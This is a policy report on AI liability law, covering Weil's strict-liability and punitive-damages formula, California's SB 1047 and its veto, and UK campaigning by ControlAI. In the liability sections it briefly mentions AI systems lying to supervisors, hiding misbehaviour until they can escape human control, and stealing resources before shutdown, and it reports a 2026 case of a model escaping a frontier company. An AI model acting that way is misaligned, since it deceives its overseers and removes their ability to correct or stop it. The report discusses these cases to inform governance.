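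State law is another obstacle, because it generally allows punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and a strictly liable developer may not even have been careless. Weil told Filan that courts were unlikely to drop this requirement, though a state legislature could. He also thought a statute might ease the constitutional problem by warning companies in advance of what they might owe. Fair warning is one purpose of the constitutional limits, but a warning alone would probably not make an award of 2,000 times the compensation constitutional.

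### Which accidents should count

A developer facing these awards would try hard to prevent the accidents that trigger them, but might do this without making a catastrophe less likely. For example, it could train a system not to lie in situations where customers tend to notice. Weil calls this a real concern, and the last fraction in his formula is part of his response to it.

EP measures how much preventing the plaintiff's kind of injury also prevents the catastrophe. If precautions that halve the risk of that injury also halve the catastrophic risk, EP is 1. If they reduce the catastrophic risk by only 10 percent, EP is 0.2. EA is the average EP across all the compensable harms the system might cause.

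Suppose the invented system could have two kinds of accident, each with a 1 in 100 chance and $50 million in damage. In one, the system lies to its supervisors to finish a task, and EP is 1. In the other, it misreads a date and spoils a warehouse full of food, and EP is 0.2. Weil's formula would set punitive damages at about $83 billion for the lying and $17 billion for the food. The developer would still pay $1 billion on average, but it would gain most by reducing the dishonesty.

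The formula also discourages a developer from hiding the problem. If the company in the original example halves the chance of the accident without changing the chance of catastrophe, CT falls by half and the award doubles to $200 billion, so the company's expected punitive damages stay the same. Weil notes that a company that eliminates the small accidents altogether is an exception, because it never has to pay. The doubling also works only if the company can pay the larger award. If it can pay no more than $10 billion in either case, halving the chance of the accident halves its expected payment, and it profits from having fewer small accidents even though the risk of catastrophe is unchanged.

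Whether punitive damages are enough therefore depends on how often dangerous systems cause small accidents first. Weil's rule of thumb in *Your AI Breaks It?* was that with 1,000 "warning shots" for every catastrophe, punitive damages can cover catastrophes up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss. The invented example has 100 accidents per catastrophe, so with an insurable limit of $10 billion, punitive damages could cover a $1 trillion catastrophe, a tenth the size of the one in the example. Weil used a limit of $1 trillion in his paper, which would easily be enough, but he told Filan that the real limit was an open question.

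The most dangerous systems might give the least warning, because a system that understood its situation could behave well until it was able to escape human control. The first accident might then be the catastrophe. Weil thinks failed attempts to escape control are also plausible, such as a system that steals money to build up resources before its owners shut it down. In 2026, Ramakrishnan reported the first known case of a misaligned model escaping a frontier company and causing trouble elsewhere, but one case does not establish how many failures like this to expect for each catastrophe. If such warnings turn out to be rare, Weil accepts that governments may have to approve AI systems before release, as the US Food and Drug Administration does with drugs.

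### Compulsory insurance

Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance before training or deploying advanced systems, with more coverage for more dangerous capabilities. A regulator would set the amount by estimating the worst harm a system could plausibly do. To deploy the system, the developer would then have to persuade an insurer to sell it an affordable policy, presumably by showing that the system was safe, or find investors willing to put up enough money to cover the risk.

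Insurance addresses several weaknesses of lawsuits. It makes more money available for victims, charges the developer for risk right away through the premium, and helps counter overconfidence. Van der Merwe and his co-authors worried about a "winner's curse", in which the companies most eager to release models are those that most underestimate the danger. A lawsuit years away will not frighten an executive who is sure that nothing will go wrong, but an insurer that expects to pay the claims may refuse to cover the company.

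The paper called this promising but expressed doubt that insurers could do the job. Insurers usually require a cap on what they might owe, and they may be unable to price a catastrophe with no precedent. Some researchers also think people overstate how closely insurers monitor their customers. If no insurer will write a policy and investors won't cover the risk themselves, the requirement becomes a ban on deployment. Weil accepts this, arguing that a developer who cannot convince anyone to bear the risk should not impose it on the public.

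The insurance plan also weakens one of Weil's arguments for liability, which is that a court does not have to judge a system until after it has failed. To set the coverage, a regulator would have to estimate the worst harm an untested model could cause. This requires less knowledge than licensing, where an agency must decide which precautions are adequate, but it is still a prediction about a new technology. Weil calls the arrangement a hybrid of liability and advance regulation.

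### Proof, delay and secrecy

A plaintiff suing under strict liability must still prove that the developer's system caused the injury. Someone whose bank password is stolen may never learn that AI was involved, let alone which model. Even if she does, one company may have built the model, another adapted it and a third sold it to the thief. Weil replies that most states apply joint and several liability, so she would have to sue only one of these companies. But she must still identify one, and for that she needs better records. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) looked to nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and cybersecurity for ways to get frontier developers to document their safety work.

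The plaintiff also has to show that the harm was foreseeable, and Weil expects disputes over how specifically it must have been foreseeable. A developer whose own executives have warned about misalignment would struggle to argue that it could not foresee a misaligned system hurting somebody. But it may not have foreseen that the system would recruit patients by deception, and a judge who defines the harm that narrowly might rule for the developer. Weil thinks judges should define it more broadly, but he could suggest no single rule that would make them do so.

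Courts are also slow. Van der Merwe and his co-authors wrote that a final judgment often comes years, sometimes decades, after the filing, and that most viable claims settle without setting a precedent. Several generations of AI models could be released in that time. Weil agrees, which is why he wants legislatures to announce the new rules before the first accident. A company that expects to pay damages will be careful from the start, so in principle the system could work without anyone winning a judgment. The same reasoning makes him less worried about juries. Their estimates of catastrophic risk would be rough, but a company deciding whether to release a model responds to the average award it expects, so individual errors matter little unless juries consistently estimate too high or too low.

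More troublingly, liability can discourage a company from looking for dangers. A safety team that writes a memo about a possible disaster creates evidence for a future plaintiff. In 2024 van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung suggested several solutions, including a legal duty to investigate risks and, for some risks, strict liability, under which the plaintiff would not have to prove carelessness and so would not need the memo. By 2026 Ramakrishnan had concluded that no change to the liability rules could adequately solve the problem. Under Weil's plan, for example, strict liability would make the memo unnecessary for compensation, but the punitive damages would depend on the risk that a reasonable person with the developer's information would have seen. The memo could therefore raise the award by billions of dollars.

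### Open models and small companies

Critics also fear that heavy liability would drive out start-ups and developers who publish their models' weights for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan lists open release among the activities that mostly benefit others. Publishing weights may help break up the power of a few large companies, for instance, but the publisher earns little from that. Under strict liability, the publisher could still face claims over copies it no longer controls.

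Weil thinks an open-weight developer might rightly be liable if a terrorist uses a modified version of its model to build a weapon. If a company withdraws because it expects to owe more in damages than it would gain, he considers that the right decision for society, apart from benefits that a subsidy could reward. He concedes that if Meta openly released a model that helped rivals catch up, and OpenAI rushed out an unsafe system in response, no court would make Meta pay. He suggests that open release might therefore need direct regulation.

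A start-up with $5 million can lose only $5 million, however much damage it does, so lawsuits alone might deter it less than they deter Google. Compulsory insurance would remove that advantage, but a start-up without a safety record might struggle to buy coverage, while a large company could set aside its own money instead. The insurance requirement could therefore favor large companies, a complaint critics had also made about licensing.

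A company might also move abroad. Weil pointed out that a foreign developer would still be liable to people it injured in a country with strict rules, though a court there might have no assets to seize. He proposed treaties under which countries would enforce one another's judgments, but doubted that the United States and China would agree to one.

### Centerpiece or gap-filler

Van der Merwe and his co-authors concluded in May 2024 that tort law should have an important but "subsidiary" role, and that they would choose regulation if they could have only one. They thought lawsuits could fill part of the gap until Congress regulated AI, and would then give companies a reason to obey the rules and sometimes to exceed them. They also thought an industry would find it harder to capture courts spread across 50 states than one agency in Washington.

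Weil replied three months later that liability should be the "centerpiece", with other policies filling its gaps. His main reason is that nobody yet knows how to make very capable AI safe. An agency that writes rules has to estimate both the danger and what would reduce it, and it knows less about the technology than the companies do. Under liability, a legislature only has to make the companies pay for harm, and the companies have to make those estimates themselves. If they judge that they should wait six months for better safety tools, liability gives them a reason to do so.

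Weil also rejected the Price-Anderson Act, the 1957 law that requires nuclear operators to carry insurance but caps what they owe. His opponents had mentioned it mainly as an example of Congress rewriting liability rules. He argued that a cap is acceptable if liability is meant to compensate victims, but not if it is meant to prevent catastrophes, because the cap removes the developer's reason to care about the worst outcomes.

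Both sides want legislatures to change the liability rules, and both want regulation that does not automatically shield companies from lawsuits, so they disagree less about policy than their labels suggest. Weil also accepts that liability has many limits. It would not stop election interference or racing between companies, and it would have little effect on AI development by governments, which can refuse to let people sue them. He would leave basic safety research to subsidies and prizes.

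The main disagreement is over catastrophes. Weil's argument is strong for accidents that a company can pay for, because strict liability would give the company good reason to be careful without requiring the government to know much about AI. For larger disasters, his plan depends on frequent warning shots, enormous punitive awards and willing insurers. If any of these is missing, developers will pay for only a fraction of the risk. This is a reason to have some regulation in advance for the worst dangers, though regulators might not know what to require. In 2026 Ramakrishnan called for government bodies or neutral experts to check whether developers are properly investigating and reducing the risks, which would at least address risks that companies choose not to investigate.

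Weil was already discussing parts of his plan with state legislators when he spoke to Filan. Many of them were afraid to pass anything that the technology lobby opposed. He also warned that American legislatures almost never make it easier to sue, and that "tort reform" usually means making it harder. He hoped that if politicians ever seriously considered a moratorium on AI development, making companies pay for the harm they cause would look like the moderate option. In February 2026 he was still arguing for liability as the central pillar of AI governance in a talk at Harvard. Harvard College (2026), which advertised the talk, said that he regularly consults with legislators.

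## 2024: California's SB 1047, from draft to veto

In 2023 Scott Wiener, a Democrat who represents San Francisco in the California State Senate, went to a series of "A.I. salons" in the city, where young researchers, entrepreneurs and activists discussed the future of AI. The New York Times traced SB 1047 to those gatherings. Wiener introduced the bill in February 2024, and its three co-sponsors supplied many of the details.

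The Center for AI Safety Action Fund helped write the bill. Economic Security California Action came up with CalCompute, the public computing cluster. It also argued for a clause that would have made cloud companies and frontier developers publish uniform prices, telling the California Senate Judiciary Committee that Amazon, Google and Microsoft controlled access to both computing power and large models. The bill that reached the committee in April therefore covered competition as well as catastrophic risk. Encode, then called Encode Justice, organized young supporters and later recruited more than 100 members of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA.

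The committee's staff listed 41 supporters, many of them AI safety groups and small AI companies, and nine opponents, nearly all trade associations. By the end of August, more than 150 organizations and people had come out against the bill. Opponents then outnumbered supporters by more than three to one, according to *AI advocacy signals new tech industry lobbying chapter in California* (Pluribus News). In an interview for *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* (Goldman, 2024), Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice said he had not expected such a large campaign.

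### What the bill required

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered AI models whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and more than $100 million of computing at market prices. It also covered a new version of such a model if fine-tuning it (training it further on new data) took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could change the operation thresholds, but the dollar thresholds would rise only with inflation. In the spring Wiener had estimated that training the largest existing models took about 10²⁵ operations, so the bill might at first have covered no model on the market.

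Developers had to guard against "critical harm", which could take four forms:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- the same amount of harm from a model that acts with little human oversight and does something that would be a serious crime if a person did it
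- other harms of comparable severity

The definitions gave no number for "mass casualties". The Future of Life Institute, which supported the bill, had asked Wiener to drop the $500 million figure because a developer testing a model would struggle to predict how much damage a cyberattack might do. Harm did not count if the model had only supplied information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

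Before training a covered model, a developer had to protect it against theft and misuse and make sure it could promptly shut the model down. The developer also had to write a safety and security protocol explaining how it would test the model, what safeguards it would use and when it would order a shutdown. The protocol had to be specific enough for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed it. The developer had to publish a copy with trade secrets and dangerous details removed, and the attorney general could see the rest.

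Before releasing the model, the developer would have to assess whether it could cause or "materially enable" critical harm, keep records that let others repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not release the model or use it internally. From 2026, an independent auditor would check compliance every year, and a senior executive would sign an annual statement of compliance. The developer would have 72 hours to report a safety incident, such as the theft of the model's weights. Cloud companies would have to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model.

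The whistleblower clause was broader than the rest of the bill. An employee could go to the attorney general or the state labor commissioner about any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if the model was too small for the rest of the bill to cover or the employer had broken no law. The clause also protected contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on these risks.

Only the attorney general could sue a developer for breaking the safety rules. If a violation injured someone, damaged property or created an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, or 30 percent for a later violation. A company that had spent $200 million on computing would owe at most $20 million for a first violation, or 4 percent of the damage from a $500 million cyberattack. The attorney general could also seek court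 orders, damages and punitive damages. The final text did not specify whose losses the damages would cover, though the March version had mentioned "persons aggrieved".

### What it added to tort law

A victim could have sued a careless AI developer under California's existing negligence rule with or without SB 1047. The bill gave victims no new right to sue, and it stated that it did not limit any existing one. It did not include strict liability or compulsory insurance, two of the main parts of Weil's plan. Punitive damages would have followed California's ordinary rules, so a company would not have paid extra for nearly causing a catastrophe.

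Most of what the bill added to existing law would have applied before anyone was hurt. Negligence law requires a company to take reasonable care, but courts usually decide what that meant only after harm has occurred. SB 1047 specified some precautions in advance and would have let the attorney general ask a judge to enforce them. It also stated that developers must take care to avoid enabling others to cause critical harm, a duty that is less clear in ordinary tort law.

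The bill would also have left more evidence for later lawsuits. Victims could have used the published protocol and audit report, and developers would have had to take reasonable care to make a model's actions traceable to that model. A court deciding whether a developer had been careful would have considered how rigorously it had investigated the risks, so failing to look into them would not have been a defense. But the court would also have compared the developer's protocol with those of companies with similar models, which might have helped the defendant if the whole industry was careless.

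Two other clauses addressed companies that try to avoid paying. A developer could not use its contracts with customers to shift liability onto them. A judge could hold every company in a related group responsible if the group had structured itself to escape liability unreasonably. Neither clause would have helped if the whole group had too little money to pay.

### The August amendments

Wiener had already changed the bill several times. The March version covered cheaper models if they performed as well as one trained with 10²⁶ operations, but by July he had added the $100 million minimum. He announced the largest set of changes on August 15, when the bill had passed the Senate and was waiting for a vote in the Assembly.

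By then, the R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047* had objected to the fees for a new agency and to civil and criminal liability for acts beyond a developer's control. It also said that developers would have to guarantee in advance that nobody could misuse their models. In *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund explained the changes clause by clause. He credited them to talks with companies, academics and open-source developers, but mostly didn't say who had asked for which. The last column of the table therefore lists people and groups known to have objected to each clause.

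| Clause | Before | After | Who had objected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard of care | Developers had to give "reasonable assurance" of safety | Developers had to take "reasonable care", and courts would weigh four listed factors | Trade groups and the R Street coalition |
| Perjury | Developers certified compliance under penalty of perjury | An executive signed a statement of compliance | Daniel Jeffries, head of the start-up Kentaurus AI |
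| New agency | A Frontier Model Division | An existing agency would set thresholds, issue guidance and regulate auditors, under a nine-member board | The R Street coalition |
| Penalties before harm | The state could fine a developer whose violation had hurt no one | The state could do so only after harm or an imminent threat | Anthropic |
| Fine-tuning | No permanent minimum cost | No duties for anyone who spent less than $10 million | Open-source developers |
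| Prices | Developers and cloud companies had to publish uniform prices | Removed | Start-ups and larger companies |

The new standard of care was the change that most affected how the bill related to tort law. "Reasonable assurance" was an unfamiliar term that a court might have read as requiring a safe result. Its replacement, "reasonable care", is the negligence test and concerns how a company behaved. Calvin defended the change, arguing that models can behave unexpectedly and nobody can foresee every harm. But under the new standard, a developer that had done everything its peers did would have had a good defense even if its model helped a terrorist, which is the weakness Weil sees in negligence law.

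Removing the perjury penalty changed less than it appeared to, since according to Calvin, existing law on giving false documents to a public agency would still apply. Losing the Frontier Model Division mattered more. In the March version, the division would have advised the attorney general on possible violations, published anonymized reports of incidents and proposed jury instructions for lawsuits by injured people. None of these were among the three duties that Calvin said would pass to the existing agency, so the attorney general would have had to find another source of technical advice.

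Anthropic had asked for the change on penalties. In a letter offering support if Wiener amended the bill, it proposed letting companies write their own safety plans and making them share liability if a poor plan contributed to a catastrophe. The amended bill adopted only part of this proposal. A company that skipped its safety tests would no longer face a fine if nothing went wrong, but the attorney general could still ask a judge to order it to comply. The March version had allowed such orders only after harm or when danger was imminent, and the final text dropped that condition. Calvin said California's ordinary rules on court orders, which require a threat of irreparable injury, would apply instead.

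The amendment also showed that Wiener had described his bill too narrowly. In a July reply to the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the start-up incubator Y Combinator, he had insisted that the attorney general could sue only if a developer failed to test its model or reduce the risk, and a catastrophe followed. If that had been right, the bill would not have needed an amendment a month later to limit penalties for harmless violations. Even the final version allowed a lawsuit when a catastrophe was imminent but had not yet happened.

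Some of the August changes made the bill stricter. Developers would have to publish their protocols and audit reports instead of sending them only to the new agency. Auditors would have to follow binding rules and could be fined for lying. But the Los Angeles Times (2024) reported that some people thought the amendments weakened the bill while making it more likely to pass. The amendments won over some critics. Samuel Hammond, a policy analyst who had opposed the bill, called the amended version very reasonable.

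### The arguments, checked against the text

Senator Scott Wiener called the bill a "light touch" measure in his office's *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*. He and the sponsors said that it mostly required what leading companies had already promised to do, and that it would place no new duties on small developers.

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI promised the White House that they would test their systems before release, protect their model weights and let outsiders report vulnerabilities. Dan Hendrycks, who leads the Center for AI Safety, argued that companies were already doing safety tests under President Biden's executive order on AI, and that a state law would last even if a future president revoked the order. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. SB 1047 would have required more than the companies had promised,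 including annual audits of their compliance with the law. Under their voluntary commitments, the companies would still have decided for themselves whether a model was safe enough to release, but SB 1047 would have let a judge overrule them.

The claim about small developers was mostly right. A start-up that built an app on someone else's model had no duties, and neither did one that fine-tuned a model for $9 million. But the R Street coalition found a real oddity in the $100 million threshold. Because computing gets cheaper, a company that trained a model just above the threshold might have to follow the rules, while a rival that trained an equally capable model for less six months later might not. Yacine Jernite, a researcher at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open models, raised another problem with Goldman. Some large models come from public bodies, charities or groups of researchers,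 which would find the requirements harder to meet than Google would.

Several of the opponents' claims do not match the text:

- Trade groups told the Judiciary Committee that the March version created a "catch-22". By their account, a developer had to prove its model safe before training it, but could not do so without training it. The committee's staff pointed out that a developer only had to decide whether it could make such a finding. If it could not, it could train the model under safeguards.
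- The tech industry group Chamber of Progress said that developers would have to prevent "every conceivable harm". The bill concerned only unreasonable risks of critical harm.
- The R Street coalition warned of criminal liability for misuse. The criminal penalty that Calvin described was for perjury, meaning a false certification by the developer, and it was gone by August.

The complaint about civil liability for other people's misuse had more substance. A developer could have owed penalties for harm a criminal caused with its model if the developer had failed to take reasonable care and the model had materially helped the criminal. Opponents considered this unfair to developers of general-purpose tools. Calvin answered that the August text followed ordinary tort law. If a criminal could just as easily have built a dangerous model from scratch, the developer would not have enabled the harm.

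Open models were the hardest case. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, wrote in Fortune that the shutdown requirement, which she called a "kill switch", would devastate open-source AI. Her fear had some basis in the early debate, because the Judiciary Committee's staff had described a switch that would stop all copies on all computers. No developer of open models could provide that. The final text required a developer to shut down only the copies it controlled. But a developer of open models still had to consider what strangers might do with a model after removing its safeguards. If they could use it to build a biological weapon, the developer could not lawfully publish the weights unless it found a way to reduce the danger.

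The R Street coalition said this would gradually phase out open-source AI near the frontier. That would happen only if frontier models turned out to be that dangerous, in which case the bill's supporters would have wanted the restriction. So the underlying disagreement was about how likely such models were. The coalition also argued that open models help safety researchers, a benefit the bill did not require anyone to weigh.

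The final text may have contained a loophole for cheaply modified models. A fine-tuned copy was a "derivative" of a covered model only if the fine-tuning had cost more than $10 million. Read literally, this definition excluded a copy whose safeguards someone had removed for a few thousand dollars. This looks like a drafting mistake. A court could still have found that the original model had materially enabled the harm.

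Opponents also said AI safety should be left to the federal government. Trade groups feared a patchwork of state rules and wanted to wait for standards from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. SB 1047 required developers to consider the institute's guidance, so it could have incorporated some federal standards, but it would not have stopped other states from writing different laws. Wiener said he would prefer one strong federal law but did not expect Congress to pass one.

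Other critics thought the bill addressed the wrong dangers. Alex Hanna of the Distributed AI Research Institute said that legislators were too worried about existential risk and should consider banning facial recognition in criminal investigations, KQED reported. Wiener told Goldman that other California bills dealt with discrimination and deepfakes, and that "you can't do everything in one bill". One of those bills, on discrimination by AI systems, failed the same summer after the Senate cut it back. Nearly 100 companies from many industries had opposed it, so its failure does not show that SB 1047 displaced it.

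### Who took which side

Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill but said they supported reasonable regulation. According to KQED, Google and Meta argued that the bill's tests and penalties would slow companies down and discourage them from sharing code. OpenAI had hired its first lobbyist in Sacramento that spring. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had told the US Senate the year before that it was "vital" for AI companies to follow safety requirements, including internal and external testing. The Judiciary Committee's staff quoted this testimony in their analysis of the bill.

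Critics often said the bill would protect the largest AI companies from competition. Most of those companies opposed it, so if they expected that benefit, they did not think it was worth the new duties. Their opposition does not prove that smaller rivals could have complied as easily, but it made the accusation much harder to sustain than it had been against licensing.

In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on a podcast that such regulation was premature and that the industry should first agree on how companies ought to scale up safely. But after the August amendments, Anthropic wrote to Governor Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs". Michael Cohen, an AI safety researcher who compared Anthropic's written requests with the amendments, found that the company had wanted optional audits, weaker whistleblower protections and no customer checks by cloud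 companies. The final bill kept the audits, the customer checks and most of the whistleblower protections.

Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, gave the bill what Pluribus News called a tepid endorsement. This helped the sponsors, because opponents had portrayed SB 1047 as the work of people hostile to technology. But Musk was not a neutral judge, since Hendrycks, whose organization's lobbying arm had co-sponsored the bill, advised xAI.

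Venture capitalists led the public campaign against the bill. In an open letter, Andreessen Horowitz said the bill would "stifle open-source AI development" and have a chilling effect on investment and small businesses. Wiener published a reply accusing Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator of inaccurate and inflammatory statements. Hendrycks said investors would have opposed the bill whatever it contained. Landon Klein of the Future of Life Institute told Pluribus News that investors were protecting their chance of large profits and had mobilized the companies in their network.

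Eight California Democrats in Congress asked Newsom to veto the bill if it passed, in a letter dated the day Wiener announced the August amendments. Zoe Lofgren, whose district includes much of Silicon Valley, had already written that the science of AI safety was in its infancy. Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, also publicly opposed the bill, citing Li's opinion. Some of the bill's supporters replied that several of these politicians had received large donations from the technology industry, which might explain why they listened to the industry but has no bearing on whether the science was ready.

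The best-known AI scientists disagreed about the bill. Geoffrey Hinton called it "very sensible", and Yoshua Bengio considered it a practical step toward requirements he had recommended. Li, Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun opposed it. Ng told Goldman that the changes had not answered the concerns of many people in technology. Some critics had financial interests, including LeCun, who was Meta's chief scientist, and Li, whose start-up had received money from Andreessen Horowitz.

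SB 1047's sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, counted more than 70 academics, more than 120 employees of frontier AI companies and several large unions among the bill's supporters in *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024). They also cited polls showing public support. The employees were unusual supporters because most of their employers had opposed the bill.

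### The votes

The Senate first passed the bill in May by 32 votes to 1. The Assembly approved the amended version on August 28, and the Senate gave final approval the next day.

Published counts of the August votes differ. Senator Scott Wiener's office announced a Senate vote of 29 to 9 and put the Assembly vote at 49 to 15 in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*. The roll call in FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* lists 48 Assembly members in favor, and Wikipedia's article of the same title gives 48 to 16 in the Assembly and 30 to 9 in the Senate. California legislators can sometimes add or change a vote after the roll call, which may explain these small differences. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* gives 41 to 9, which is probably an early Assembly tally, since 41 votes is the minimum needed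 to pass.

The bill passed comfortably on any of these counts, but opposition in the Senate had grown from one vote to nine over the summer. Newsom's decision was effectively final. Overriding a veto would have taken 54 votes in the Assembly and 27 in the Senate, and the bill had enough support in the Senate but was at least five votes short in the Assembly. The legislature had not overridden any governor since 1979.

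### Newsom's veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, a day before his deadline. His main objection was that it selected models by their cost and the computing power used to train them. Newsom (2024) warned in *SB 1047 Veto Message* that smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous, so the law could give the public a "false sense of security". He also complained that it ignored whether a system operated in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. In his view, it imposed strict standards on "even the most basic functions" if a large model performed them.

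The point about small models was a correct reading of the bill. The state agency could lower the threshold for computing operations but not the $100 million minimum cost, so it could not have extended the rules to a dangerous model that cost less. Trade groups led by the California Chamber of Commerce had made the same argument to the Judiciary Committee in the spring, although some supporters said that nobody really held this objection, since most opponents wanted less regulation of small developers. The objection is a stronger reason to add a test for dangerous cheap models than to leave expensive ones unregulated.

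The point about basic functions was more misleading. The bill would have required a safety protocol and an audit for a covered model that summarized emails, but these concerned weapons, cyberattacks and similar disasters, not how the model summarized emails. The factors Newsom wanted to use would not have dealt with those disasters, because a chatbot that can help someone make a biological weapon is dangerous even if its owner markets it for homework. His approach makes more sense for harms such as discrimination in hiring, which depend on how a company uses the system.

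Newsom agreed with the sponsors on several issues. He wrote that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He also rejected the argument that AI regulation should be left to the federal government, writing that a "California-only approach may well be warranted" if Congress did nothing. His message did not discuss open-source models or liability for misuse, two of the opponents' main complaints. He said that rules should rest on evidence about how AI systems were developing, and Wiener called any suggestion that SB 1047 lacked such a basis "patently absurd". Wiener had justified the threshold to the Judiciary Committee by noting that a model's average performance rises predictably with computing power. That supports testing the largest models, but it does not show at what size they become dangerous.

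Others doubted that the veto message gave Newsom's real reasons. Before the veto, Adam Kovacevich, the head of Chamber of Progress, had predicted it to Pluribus News, saying that Newsom saw the technology industry as the "crown jewel" of the state's economy. The message fits this explanation, since Newsom noted near the beginning that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action blamed the influence of a wealthy industry. Some supporters of the bill pointed to rich investors who opposed it and had helped Newsom survive the 2021 recall election. These connections could have given the investors access to Newsom, but they are not evidence that a donor decided the outcome.

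The timing partly supports the doubters. Wiener had asked the governor's office for comments during the summer, and said afterward that he would have welcomed its criticisms while he could still amend the bill. Trade groups had been attacking the threshold since the spring, so Newsom could have raised that objection much earlier. On the other hand, governors often avoid negotiating over bills that have not reached them, and Newsom had told reporters in May that legislators should respond to calls for regulation without overdoing it. He also signed more than a dozen other AI bills in the month of the veto, so he was not simply refusing to regulate the industry.

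On the day of the veto, Newsom announced a group of outside experts, including Li, to advise the state on AI. The group's work led to SB 53, the disclosure law he signed a year later. That law also used computing power to identify the models it covered, which suggests that in 2024 he objected less to the threshold than to what SB 1047 required of companies whose models exceeded it.

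## After the veto: which risks advocates name, and what surveys show

SB 1047's sponsors had asked California to guard against disasters of a stated size, such as a cyberattack that caused $500 million in damage. After the veto, some groups that wanted AI laws spoke more openly about human extinction, while others campaigned on harms that families were already suing over, such as the suicides of teenagers who had confided in chatbots.

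### The dangers advocates name

ControlAI, the London group that wants to ban superintelligence, puts extinction first among AI's risks. Its *Campaign Statement* opens by reporting that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company executives want "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" to be a global priority. At the start of December 2026, a new American group, Irreplaceable, launched a seven-figure campaign to halt all frontier AI development. It modeled itself on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). Groups that name extinction tend to ask for a ban or a pause, because a fine would be useless after an extinction.

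A smaller catastrophe is easier to legislate for because drafters can define it. In the House of Lords, the Liberal Democrat Tim Clement-Jones proposed an emergency power to switch off AI systems. TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems* reported him saying it would let the government "halt a runaway system before it can compromise our critical national infrastructure".

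National security arguments appeal to legislators who distrust regulation, and the CAIS Action Fund had long introduced itself in those terms. In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel told the House of Commons that superintelligence would be "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres". But opponents of regulation also cite national security. President Trump has resisted slowing AI down because he fears China would gain an advantage, and a legislator who hears that AI is a matter of national strength may conclude that the country should build it faster.

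Campaigners for children can point to victims. In September 2025 Common Sense Media and dozens of other groups wrote to Governor Newsom that "the children of California cannot afford to wait any longer for protection". Advocates have also cited harm to children to defend state AI laws in general. When Republicans in Congress tried to block such laws, a campaigner at the progressive group Demand Progress said voters were angry about "Big Tech's rogue AI telling teens to commit suicide", according to Common Dreams' *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks*. That argument would also help to save state laws unrelated to teenagers, such as one about AI and biological weapons.

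Consumer protection is the most familiar of these approaches, because legislators already have laws on labels and defective goods. A 2025 California bill would require companies to give users a "clear and conspicuous notification" that they were talking to a machine. But consumer law mainly protects customers, which is a weakness when the concern is catastrophe. If someone used AI to design a pathogen, the victims might never have used the product themselves.

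### ControlAI in the British Parliament

ControlAI's staff began briefing British politicians in late 2024, though its accounts of the start range from September to December. About three people did this work, and they had no contacts in Parliament. They emailed politicians, met those who were willing, explained why superintelligence might cause human extinction, and asked each one to sign the campaign statement.

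In *What we learned from briefing 140 lawmakers on the threat*, a ControlAI adviser recalls that several MPs and aides warned the group early on, "Nobody will add their name to a statement with the word extinction in it." The adviser found this discouraging but kept the word, reasoning that a few negative reactions were not enough evidence to abandon a central message.

The warning turned out to be wrong. California Insider's *More than 100 UK lawmakers back call for regulations on advanced AI* reported that ControlAI passed 100 supporters in December 2025. By May 5, 2026, it had 125, with 93 at Westminster and 32 in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures, according to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, a forum post by lgonza and a co-author. About half of the politicians who were not already supporters when they met ControlAI signed afterward.

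The wording probably made signing easier. It includes no call for a ban, and the first sentence only reports what scientists and executives have said about extinction, so signers did not have to predict it themselves. The second sentence praises specialized AI for science and medicine, and the third says that superintelligence "would compromise national and global security". In the last, signers ask the government to deliver the binding regulation it had already promised, so a Labour MP could sign without opposing Labour policy.

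The forum post compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and judged it among the fastest for its size. Zero Hour, which campaigns for a climate and nature bill, took about five and a half years to win the support of 246 parliamentarians. The post's writers disclosed that they belong to a group that collaborates with ControlAI, and they chose the comparisons themselves. ControlAI had not yet matched one of the eight, Friends of the Earth's "Big Ask" campaign, which won the signatures of 64 percent of MPs for a climate law that Parliament passed in 2008.

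ControlAI's support came mostly from backbenchers, who do not set government policy. By lgonza's count, ministers held at least 530 documented meetings about AI with the industry and its allies from late 2024 to the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI.

The campaign led to action in Parliament. The House of Lords held two debates on superintelligence. In March 2026, Sobel and other MPs proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill that would have let a minister order the shutdown of data centers or AI systems in an emergency. They defined an emergency partly as a reasonable likelihood of "severe large-scale harm to human life". The definition gave no figure for deaths or damage, so it would have left more to the minister's judgment than SB 1047 left to a court. According to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*, the government rejected the idea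 of a kill switch.

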